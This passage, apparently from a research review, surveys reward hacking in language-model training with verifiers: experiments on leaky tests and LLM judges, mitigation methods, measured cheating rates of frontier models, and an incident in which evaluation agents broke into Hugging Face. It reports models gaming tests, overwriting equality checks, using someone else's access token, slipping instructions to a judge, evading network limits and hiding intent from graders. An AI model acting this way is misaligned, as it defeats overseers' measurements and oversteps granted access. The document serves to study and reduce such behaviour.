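Here s is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the fraction of training steps that gave the model something to learn from. The coefficient b was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate answers on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.5, the loss is 0.18 with the first kind of verifier and 0.08 with the second. Both s and u could be measured early, since s requires no training and u requires only a short pilot run.

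The researchers then repeated the experiment with different software, hardware and models. Overrating was again worse, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.3 originally, but the 95% interval for the new factor ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The size of the loss from the sufficiency check did not replicate. It was 0.218 in the original experiment but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repeat runs. Adapter size, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the difference. A better starting point did matter for Phi-3.5-mini, which lost almost nothing when it started at 0.672 but lost 0.087 when more initial fine-tuning raised its start to 0.764. A model may need some skill before it can exploit a verifier, so experiments on small models may underestimate the problem.

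Other researchers have had mixed results with random errors. On code generation, Gupta and Joshi report that a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, although J was 0.3 in both cases. With a correct verifier, the score was 20.8. Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on grade-school math, where random false failures did more damage. A model can't learn to trigger random false passes, so both results are only weak evidence about exploits. The case for treating false passes as the more dangerous error rests mainly on those a model can learn to trigger.

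Engineers who replace a rule-based verifier with a language model to reduce false rejections may introduce an error that the model being trained can exploit. Programs that compare a math answer with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers, often because the answer is in an unexpected format. On one set of 500 math problems, such a program wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In a separate training experiment, a rule-based checker lowered the final accuracy, but with a fine-tuned language model as the verifier, the reward rose away from the true score after about 450 steps.

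### Checking the tests before training

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looks for loopholes in verifiers before training by fuzzing them, which means feeding them many generated inputs to find ones they handle wrongly. The verifiers check math answers, code, and tool calls written in JSON, a structured text format. Typical faults in code verifiers are running only the tests that the model can see and accepting printed output as proof that the code works. Because the fuzzing happens before training, it doesn't measure whether a model would have exploited these faults.

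In 2026 Rajan audited two sets of software-repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, with an automated attacker that looked for wrong patches the tests would accept. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. On R2E-Gym it succeeded on at least 25%.

When a language model wrote new tests, 61.9% of them rejected the correct patch, so the repair replaced false passes with false failures. A more careful procedure, which checked the repairs in isolated software environments, fixed 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60. Rajan did not train a model on the repaired tasks, but named this as the natural next experiment.

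### Training on leaky tests and on better ones

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran that experiment on another benchmark, MBPP, and committed to a written plan before collecting the data. MBPP consists of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of the problems, rewarding it with the original tests in one condition and with only the additional tests in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 new problems with the additional tests. The loopholes were already in the benchmark rather than planted for the experiment.

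The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but models trained on the better tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). That is well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand for calling the original tests no worse. With five runs, the experiment could not reliably detect a true difference between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, so it can't rule out that the original tests are slightly worse. Both groups improved over the starting model.

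A small audit predicted where false passes would occur. Zhang drew 16 answers to each problem from the model before training and measured what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This fraction had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. On the problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of all false passes.

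The additional tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false passes and found that only 47.6% of the programs were wrong. In the rest, the additional tests had rejected acceptable code or used invalid inputs, or the program had run out of time. Zhang's first estimate was 68.8%, which fell as the review ruled out more of these cases.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models. The last row of the table concerns only the new problems that the audit had flagged.

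| Measure | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between audit and false passes in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false-pass share on flagged training problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Rewarded false passes that were genuinely wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Advantage of better tests on flagged new problems | 1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but uncertain |

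The effect in the last row changes sign between models, so it is not firm evidence that leaky tests do lasting harm to performance on particular kinds of problem. Zhang did not plan that comparison in advance and treats it as exploratory.

The models did not learn to exploit the tests more over time. For Qwen, the false-pass share of rewarded answers was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, which fits the view that RLVR selects among things a model already does. The share also did not grow in twelve further runs of 800 steps with the other two models, although a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

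These results look much better than the collapses in other experiments, probably because the errors were of a different type. A model that learns to use a word like "python" can earn reward on every problem. The false passes on MBPP were honest attempts with bugs that a few weak tests missed. In the largest group, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to learn. Short problems and small models also leave little room for a deliberate exploit. Zhang makes no claim about larger models, longer tasks or longer training.

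### Four judges instead of one

A language model can also judge answers when no answer key exists. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model says "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math, using the current version of the model as its own evaluator throughout training. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely matching that of a model trained on the true answers.

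With continued training, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer many times. The evaluator tended to agree with any solution containing a claim that it was correct.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Because the rewards are logarithms of probabilities, one low probability lowers the average sharply. If three evaluators give 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.1, the average is the same as if all four had given 0.52. An exploit that works on only three of the four should therefore earn a low reward.

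The ensemble made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators came from different developers and had different pretraining, so this ensemble was more varied than most earlier ones, but it had the same weakness as the reward ensembles of 2023. Even the strongest models make similar mistakes as judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

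### Adding a few true answers

Giving the evaluator a small share of the correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and showed it the true answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why so little was enough. Without the true answer, a persuasive phrase might raise the evaluator's probability from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator has the true answer and lowers the probability of a wrong one from 0.99 to 0.01, the reward falls by 4.6. A rare penalty of that size can outweigh many small gains. The researchers themselves suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. They tested one small model on one dataset and trained the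 evaluator alongside the model it judged.

Egashira and colleagues needed far more correct feedback to counter the loopholes they planted. Using an exact verifier on every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse, and the model still produced the rewarded keyword. The flawed verifier gave full reward for the keyword on the other steps, which strongly reinforced its use. How much checking an engineer needs therefore depends on how much reward the exploit earns between checks.

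Moya and colleagues extend their proof about the training record to fixes. Wrong accepted answers can't be identified from the record, so no method that uses it alone can guarantee fewer exploits without also losing correct answers. The same update can help or do harm, depending on which accepted answers are correct. They propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness and using the results to adjust each training step. Under stated conditions, the adjustment makes exploits less likely and correct answers more likely. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the trend.

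### Changing the training updates

The same proof shows that regularization can't guarantee a reduction in only the exploits, because a KL penalty or any other restriction on how the model changes uses no information about which accepted answers are correct. Regularization can still help in practice if exploits are further from the starting model than correct answers are.

Limiting the size of updates protected a model from random errors. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the run with 15% random errors per feature ended at 0.678 with a gradient cap and 0.083 without one. However, the capped runs with the sufficiency check still learned to pad their explanations.

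Another approach corrects the rewards for the verifier's known error rates. Cai and colleagues send about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when the false failures depended on the answer's format, accuracy was 31.2% with the correction and 20.4% without it. With a real checker, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, the method failed when the reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates. No one has tested it against false passes that a model can trigger.

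Wu and Tang used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in the model's internal activations that tracked cheating as it developed. During training, they reduced the credit for answers that scored high on this direction. The rate at which Phi-4-mini rewrote its evaluator fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same direction only when the model wrote answers, without changing the training credit, left the cheating rate at 72.3%.

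With this fix, the model still cheated on a quarter of its answers, and the experiment tested only one small model and one planted exploit. The fix also requires a direction that separates cheating from honest work, and the direction for flattery in reward models did not make a comparable distinction. An exploit that looks like an ordinary buggy solution, as on MBPP, would be much harder to detect this way.

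### Changing the examples and the instructions

Models pick up some exploits from the data they see before reinforcement learning, so engineers can remove those exploits from that data. Khalifa and colleagues filtered their example solutions by whether each one solved the task, instead of whether it passed the verifier, and this removed the cheating that the models had inherited from the examples. Such filtering works only if engineers can reliably check the examples, and it would not have helped the two models that learned to cheat without them.

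Correcting the reward later may not remove a model's ability to cheat. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which a model's cheating rate fell to 3% under a correct reward, but its internal ability to cheat remained. Penalizing a model for thoughts about cheating in its visible reasoning can teach it to hide the cheating and continue.

Changing the instructions given in training can limit what else a model learns from cheating. Zhang also cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found in Anthropic's production training environments that a model that learns to exploit its rewards can become misaligned much more broadly. One remedy was to tell the model during training that the exploits were acceptable. It still learned to exploit its rewards, but the broader misbehavior largely disappeared.

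That remedy would fail the first of the four tests because the exploit remains, although it reduces a more serious consequence. It may also matter little for leaky tests like those in MBPP, because the broader misbehavior seems to depend on the model treating its actions as cheating, and a model that writes a program with an unnoticed bug isn't cheating. Zhang's experiment did not test whether rewarding such programs changes a model's behavior elsewhere.

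## 2025–2026: how often released models exploit their tests

Most of those training experiments used small models and loopholes that researchers had planted. Since 2025, testing organizations and developers have also published how often large, released models cheat on their tasks. The rates range from under 1% to over 60%, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests.

### METR's counts for o3

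METR measures how well AI agents do software and AI research tasks on their own. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 beat the scoring program without doing the task. When asked for a fast GPU program, o3 wrote one that searched the running scorer for the correct answer and returned it. The program also switched off the synchronization that the timer relied on, so it appeared correct and almost infinitely fast. In another run, o3 replaced the operation that checks whether two values are equal with one that always returned true.

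o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. It cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they use different supporting software.

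Both rates may be well below the true ones. On RE-Bench, the researchers read the runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three task groups where they had found cheating. That method doesn't work on HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, so they had another model flag suspicious runs and checked those by hand. When they tried both methods on the same runs by an older Claude model, they found five real cases, only two of which both methods caught.

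METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR also added four different instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times, but the instructions made little difference. When told to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, it planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. People who did METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do.

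Cheating on METR's tests earns o3 no reward, because METR doesn't train it on the results. METR treats the cheating as evidence of a habit that o3 learned in training, where similar tricks earned reward.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Anthropic evaluates its models on coding problems that it has made impossible. One test might require a function to return 4 for a certain input while another requires 5 for the same input. The model can keep trying until it gives up or cheats, and a classifier counts the cheats. Anthropic evaluates each model twice, once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt that asks for a general solution, forbids hard-coding the test cases and tells the model to report impossible tasks.

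The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The next two come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, in which Anthropic published the rates as a chart. The last comes from a summary of the Claude Opus 4.7 results on the website All Things How.

| Model | Published with | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
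| Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 30% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 53% | 20% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 55% | 35% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 45% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The two rows for Opus 4.6 give different rates with the instruction, 23% and 37.5%. Anthropic may have changed the test in between. Anthropic also writes that Mythos Preview hacked less than all its previous models, which doesn't fit the 30% it had published for Haiku 4.5. It had to correct the test's results once before, according to a September 2025 changelog entry in its *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models. Comparisons between rows published together are therefore safer than comparisons across the whole table.

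The samples are probably small as well. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, allowing for rounding, as 40 attempts per model would produce. If each model had 40 attempts, a measured rate of 45% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 60%, and six of the seven rates without the instruction fall inside that range. These rates are not evidence that newer models cheat less by default.

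The effect of the instruction is clearer. When told not to cheat, Opus 4.7 cheated 12.5% of the time, against 37.5% for Opus 4.6 in the same comparison. With 40 attempts each, that would be 5 cheats against 15, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But Opus 4.6's own card reports a rate of 23%, which would reduce the gap to about 4 attempts.

The two columns measure different kinds of failure. Anthropic calls many of these tasks "extremely under-specified", so a model that hard-codes an answer without the instruction may have misjudged what the user wanted, while one that does so after the instruction has disobeyed a plain request. The first column is still closer to what most users will see, because few think to forbid cheating.

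Anthropic also picked hard coding problems from its training distribution on which earlier models had often cheated. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cheated on 0% of them, Sonnet 4.5 on 1% and Haiku 4.5 on 6%. A second count, based on hidden tests that the submitted code had to pass, also gave 0% for both Opus models. Yet the same two models cheated on at least half of the impossible tasks. Anthropic seems to have removed the cheats it knew about on the kind of problem it trains on, but the models still cheated when nothing else would pass. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, since a model can often solve an ordinary task honestly with enough effort.

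### Computer use and everyday work

The instruction was less reliable outside coding. Anthropic edited a set of computer-use tasks so that the method the user asked for no longer worked. For example, when asked to forward an email that didn't exist, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. *Reward Hacking* reports that Opus 4.6 used such workarounds in 24.0% of runs by default and in 31.6% when the system prompt discouraged them. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%. Engineers who had tested Opus 4.6 only on code could have expected the instruction to halve its cheating here too.

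Similar behavior appeared in real work at Anthropic. An employee asked Opus 4.6 to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it instead of asking the employee to log in.

Such cases are rare as a share of all work. When Anthropic monitored earlier versions of Mythos Preview, it found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. It saw the same behavior to a lesser extent in the final version. This figure is compatible with the 37.5% on impossible tasks because a completion is a much smaller unit than a task and most work has an honest solution. A rate of 0.01% would still mean about 100 attempts per million completions.

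Anthropic also looked for these habits in training, where they can earn reward, by sampling several hundred thousand transcripts from across Mythos Preview's training. The model tried to get past network restrictions and download data that would shortcut the task in about 0.05% of episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, it extended its own access after being blocked, for example by recovering information that the task had deliberately hidden. In early internal use, a previous version tried to slip instructions to a language-model judge into its submission after the judge had rejected its work several times. Anthropic saw fewer than 10 such attempts and doubts that this one would fool most judges.

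*Reward Hacking* reports that when Anthropic compared the pretrained model with the finished one, cheating on tasks had increased more than any other type of misaligned behavior. Anthropic traced at least some of these effects to specific training data that reinforced related behavior.

### Gray Swan's ranking

A weakness of everything Anthropic publishes about its own models is that the company chose the tests. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched an outside comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking.

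iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* both relay the results from TechCrunch. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both came in at 4.1%, and models from the two companies took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Two closed models did worse still: xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

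Gray Swan's own announcement lists a slightly different group of leaders (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol), with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. The two accounts may use slightly different versions of the results, but the same companies lead in both.

The spread in cheating rates is far too wide to be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. All of these companies train capable models with reinforcement learning, so frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of it. The grouping by company also suggests that training choices matter more than a model's size or price. Sonnet 5.5 stayed under 10% even though it is in Anthropic's middle tier, below Opus.

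The tracker's ranking can't establish how hard each developer tried to prevent exploits, because Gray Swan observes only the finished models' behavior. A low rate could come from sounder verifiers, filtered examples, penalties for cheating, or training tasks that happened to offer few loopholes. A high rate could come from neglect, or from training on tasks that resembled Gray Swan's scenarios and had flaws the model learned to use. Testing several generations of each company's models on the same scenarios would help separate these explanations, preferably alongside some record of what changed in training.

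A company's effort can also vary by problem. The tracker also has a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, but a different Google model had the worst reported rate on another benchmark.

Small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. One cheat in 25 runs would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies that Gray Swan ran each scenario several times. But repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent evidence. A model that cheated every time on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 4%, close to the scores of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and replacing that scenario could bring its score to zero.

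Gray Swan also has business ties with companies it ranks. According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, it provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Customers appear at both ends of the ranking, and Nvidia, its partner on 12 of the benchmarks, did badly on two of them, so favoritism toward clients probably doesn't explain the broad pattern. The tie to OpenAI is still a reason for a second laboratory to repeat the test.

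These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures. Opus 4.7 cheated on 45% of impossible coding tasks and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but the tasks were different too, so the gap doesn't show a tenfold improvement.

### Scores that include cheating

Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider either figure robust.

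Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks of a certain length honestly and passes another 20% by cheating. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate is 40% and its horizon is shorter than these tasks. If they count as successes, the rate is 60% and the horizon is longer. Because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, this 20-point difference can change the horizon a lot. Neither score is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done some of those tasks honestly.

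Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, compared ordinary scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software-repair tasks, with scores under a stricter setup. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of the tasks in the ordinary setup and 82.0% in the stricter one. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap of any model. Cursor says the ordinary score mixed coding ability with access to known fixes.

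Cursor concluded that reward hacking is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, though the GPT models it tested generally had smaller gaps. This is only one vendor's test, but Cursor had no commercial reason to publish its own model's poor result. The gap only approximates the cheating rate, because some of the 9.1 points may come from tasks that Opus 4.8 could have solved only with help that an ordinary programmer would consider fair, and a model that copied a fix may have been able to write it unaided.

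*Reward Hacking* describes two new tricks that Anthropic found when it tested how well Mythos Preview could do AI research. In a test of how much the model could speed up training code, it moved nearly all the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part. In a forecasting test, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic checked every transcript for such problems, excluded the affected trials from its results, and had people review every run with a maximum score. These checks work as long as people can tell a clever optimization from a trick, which METR found sometimes took expert knowledge of the task and a careful reading of the code.

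### The Hugging Face incident

Exploit rates count every cheat equally, but some do far more damage than others. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

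According to METR, the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. That motive would connect the incident to reward gaming. The 2025 report had already found that o3 cheated most where it could read the scoring function. In the Hugging Face case, the agents apparently looked for information about the scorer on another company's systems.

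METR's account of the motive is a cautious inference from what the agents wrote and did. The agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation, where the task is to break into systems, so they may have treated an outside target as part of the exercise. METR had raised that possibility in 2025, noting that models might regard some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. If the agents did see it that way, the intrusion was partly a misunderstanding of the limits.

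This evaluation might add a few points to one model's hack rate, which also counts minor cheats such as hard-coding a test case. A company could halve its rate by removing the minor cheats without fixing the dangerous ones.

### When a model may recognize the test

Using any of these rates to predict behavior outside tests assumes that a model behaves the same way in both settings. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during its main behavioral tests and estimates that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic considers that low enough for its overall picture of the model to hold.

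Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time when it thinks the work is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 29% of the time, the measured rate is 7.1%, which is a tolerable error. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, the measured rate is 1%, which would rank among the best on Gray Swan's tracker. Anthropic's 29% comes from conversations and scenarios designed to seem natural. An impossible coding task or a scenario with an obvious loophole may be easier to recognize as a test, and nobody has published how often models suspected one in the evaluations behind the hack rates above. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model cheats more when it takes a task for a game.

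Reading the model's reasoning used to be a good check. In 2025 OpenAI used a classifier written by METR to check the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's earlier requests to o3, and sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. In the flagged cases, the reasoning described the cheating about as openly as the model's output did. Mythos Preview's reasoning sometimes revealed less. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning. In one, it was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. *Reward Hacking* mentions another case, from a test of dangerous capabilities, in which the model had a near-perfect answer that obviously came from cheating and submitted a less suspicious one.

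METR had warned that it would need to look harder if blatant cheating disappeared, because penalties for cheating can teach a model to hide it. Gray Swan's lowest rates, such as 0.8%, are good news if its scenarios would also catch subtle cheating, but the announcement doesn't explain how Gray Swan identifies a cheat.

OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The company explained which alignment tests it had built after training, which matters because a model can pass a test that resembles its training without having learned anything general. It also wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

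Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the most concrete example of what tests can miss. Before letting employees use the model as an agent, the company held it back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks, including a search for recent misbehavior in training. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behavior Anthropic observed appeared later, while employees were using the model for long sessions of real work under monitoring. Anthropic's review concluded that the checks had not tested the model hard enough in such sessions.

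## Whether the earlier record predicts what happens with verifiers

Engineers who patch a verifier want to know whether the patch will last. The longest record of repairs to language-model rewards comes from RLHF, where researchers have been correcting for length since 2020 and for flattery since about 2023. Researchers disagree on whether verifier patches will work about as well as those fixes, better, or worse.

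### Who expects what

Wang and colleagues treat RLHF and RLVR as one phenomenon, which they explain with a "proxy compression hypothesis". People want many things from an answer, and any reward has to compress them into one score. Very different answers then get the same score, and training moves toward whichever is easiest to produce. With a reward model, that may be an answer with a surface trait such as length. With a verifier, it may be a guessed answer with an invented derivation in front of it. On this account, the source of the reward hardly matters, and patching one behavior at a time can't be enough. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* directly measures one case where a verifier can't tell different answers apart. A verifier that read only the final decision preferred the worse of two explanations 50.4% of the time, which is about chance.

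Lamparth and colleagues' definitions cover any reward that is a single number, including a verifier's verdict, but their experiments used only learned reward models. They argue that engineers refine learned rewards in rounds, so a bias that one round displaces can become the next round's target. In *Lecture 9* of the course based on his textbook, Lambert gives the general rule as "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it". He treats models that exploit graders and test harnesses as a current example.

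Srivastava and Aggarwal are far more optimistic about verifiers in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). They write that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking" because a model can't trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. But they also warn that a model will aggressively exploit gaps in a test suite, so their claim holds only for verifiers without gaps.

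Lambert made a more modest case for optimism in April 2025, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. Over-optimizing the reward in RLHF made models repeat random tokens. He argued that in o3 it produced a model that was very good at its tasks but worse at explaining itself, and that sometimes claimed actions it had never taken. He expected more complex training to fix this, partly because the system that runs the model can check whether an action happened. He also thought that nothing "too alarming" had happened yet, which is no longer true after the Hugging Face break-in.

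The most pessimistic forecast comes from a 2025 forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. According to the post, older systems mostly found exploits by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how the scoring works and cheat on purpose. When researchers at Palisade asked models to beat a strong chess engine, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position.

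These positions overlap. Wang and colleagues also expect the risk to grow as models become more capable, and the forum post concedes that AI companies have strong reasons to fix reward hacking, because it makes their models less usable and slows further reinforcement learning.

### Reasons to expect verifiers to go better

A verifier's mistake often comes from a specific error in its code. Gupta and Joshi describe a math checker that accepted answers off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. An engineer can describe that error in a sentence, fix it, and add a test to keep it from returning. A reward model's slight preference for a confident tone can't be traced to a particular place in the code.

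Engineers can also block some exploits without changing the model. For example, an agent can't overwrite a grading program if it lacks write permission. Wang and colleagues recommend sealed environments, in which the agent's actions can't alter the reward signal. Flattery can't be blocked this way, because the flattering text is the answer itself.

The formula for the optimally trained model gives a further reason for optimism. In theory, strong optimization against a 0-or-1 verifier keeps accepted answers in their original proportions. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 8% of the time, uses exploit A 2% of the time and exploit B 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Strong optimization gives 73% honest answers, 18% A and 9% B. Patching A changes this to 89% honest answers and 11% B. Exploit B becomes more common, but most of the probability freed from A goes to honest answers.

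On a hard problem, with an honest rate of 0.1% and the same exploits, patching A raises honest answers only from 3% to 9%, while use of B rises from 32% to 91%. So the theory predicts that patching one exploit will shift the model to another mainly where it can rarely succeed honestly. This fits the experiments in which models cheated most readily when honest reward was scarce, and the high rates of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

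Partial fixes follow a similar rule. In the padding example, halving the bias and then halving β returned the padding to its original level. Now suppose a patched verifier catches an exploit at random 90% of the time, so the exploit earns 0.1 on average while an honest solution earns 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the honest solution over the exploit by e⁹, or about 8,100. Stronger optimization, meaning a lower β, makes the exploit rarer still.

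If the model has no honest solution, the only alternative to the exploit is failure, which earns 0. Optimization multiplies the odds of the exploit against failure by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01, so stronger optimization defeats the patch in this case. If a patch always catches nine variants of an exploit and always misses the tenth, the tenth still earns full reward, so optimization of any strength does not favor honest work over it.

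Real training only approximates this optimum, and some studies found that training amplified exploits. Still, the calculation suggests checking, for any patch, whether the model can solve the task honestly and whether any variant of the exploit still passes every time.

### Where the optimistic case runs out

Proof checkers are impossible to trick only in a narrow sense. Lean is a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. Its core certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but can't certify that the statement expresses the problem someone wanted to solve. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks, 398 of them mechanically proven. The faults included empty statements that are trivially true and statements that nobody could prove.

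Many verifiers are also learned models rather than programs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares verifiers during reinforcement learning on math problems, using GPT-4o's judgments as ground truth on 1,000 sampled training questions at each checkpoint. The model learned to fool a fine-tuned language-model verifier with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text. Neither a rule-based verifier nor a language-model verifier without the fine-tuning showed this instability, so a learned verifier doesn't always fail in this way, at least within one run.

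Verifiers vary in how much they resemble reward models. A program that compares a number with an answer key resembles one least, while a language model that judges free text is close to being one. As developers extend RLVR from math to medicine and open-ended writing, they rely more on such judges, so the RLHF record becomes more relevant.

With verifiers, ground truth outside the training reward is easier to get than in preference training, where the only check is other people's opinions. Engineers can hold back some tests or obtain a few correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study without an answer key, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. In another study, an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited the judge. But someone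 has to run these checks, because Moya and colleagues' proof suggests that the training record alone gives no sign that anything is wrong.

### Reasons to expect them to go worse

An agent can act on its environment as well as write an answer. Wang and colleagues rank exploits by what the model manipulates: surface traits of the text, then the link between reasoning and answer, then the judge, then the files, tools and logs around the task. RLHF's length bias and much of its flattery belong to the first group. The forum post describes an OpenAI coding model that hit an error in Pandas, a widely used data library, and wrote a fake local version so that the tests would pass. It then replaced 19 other files in the project with stubs.

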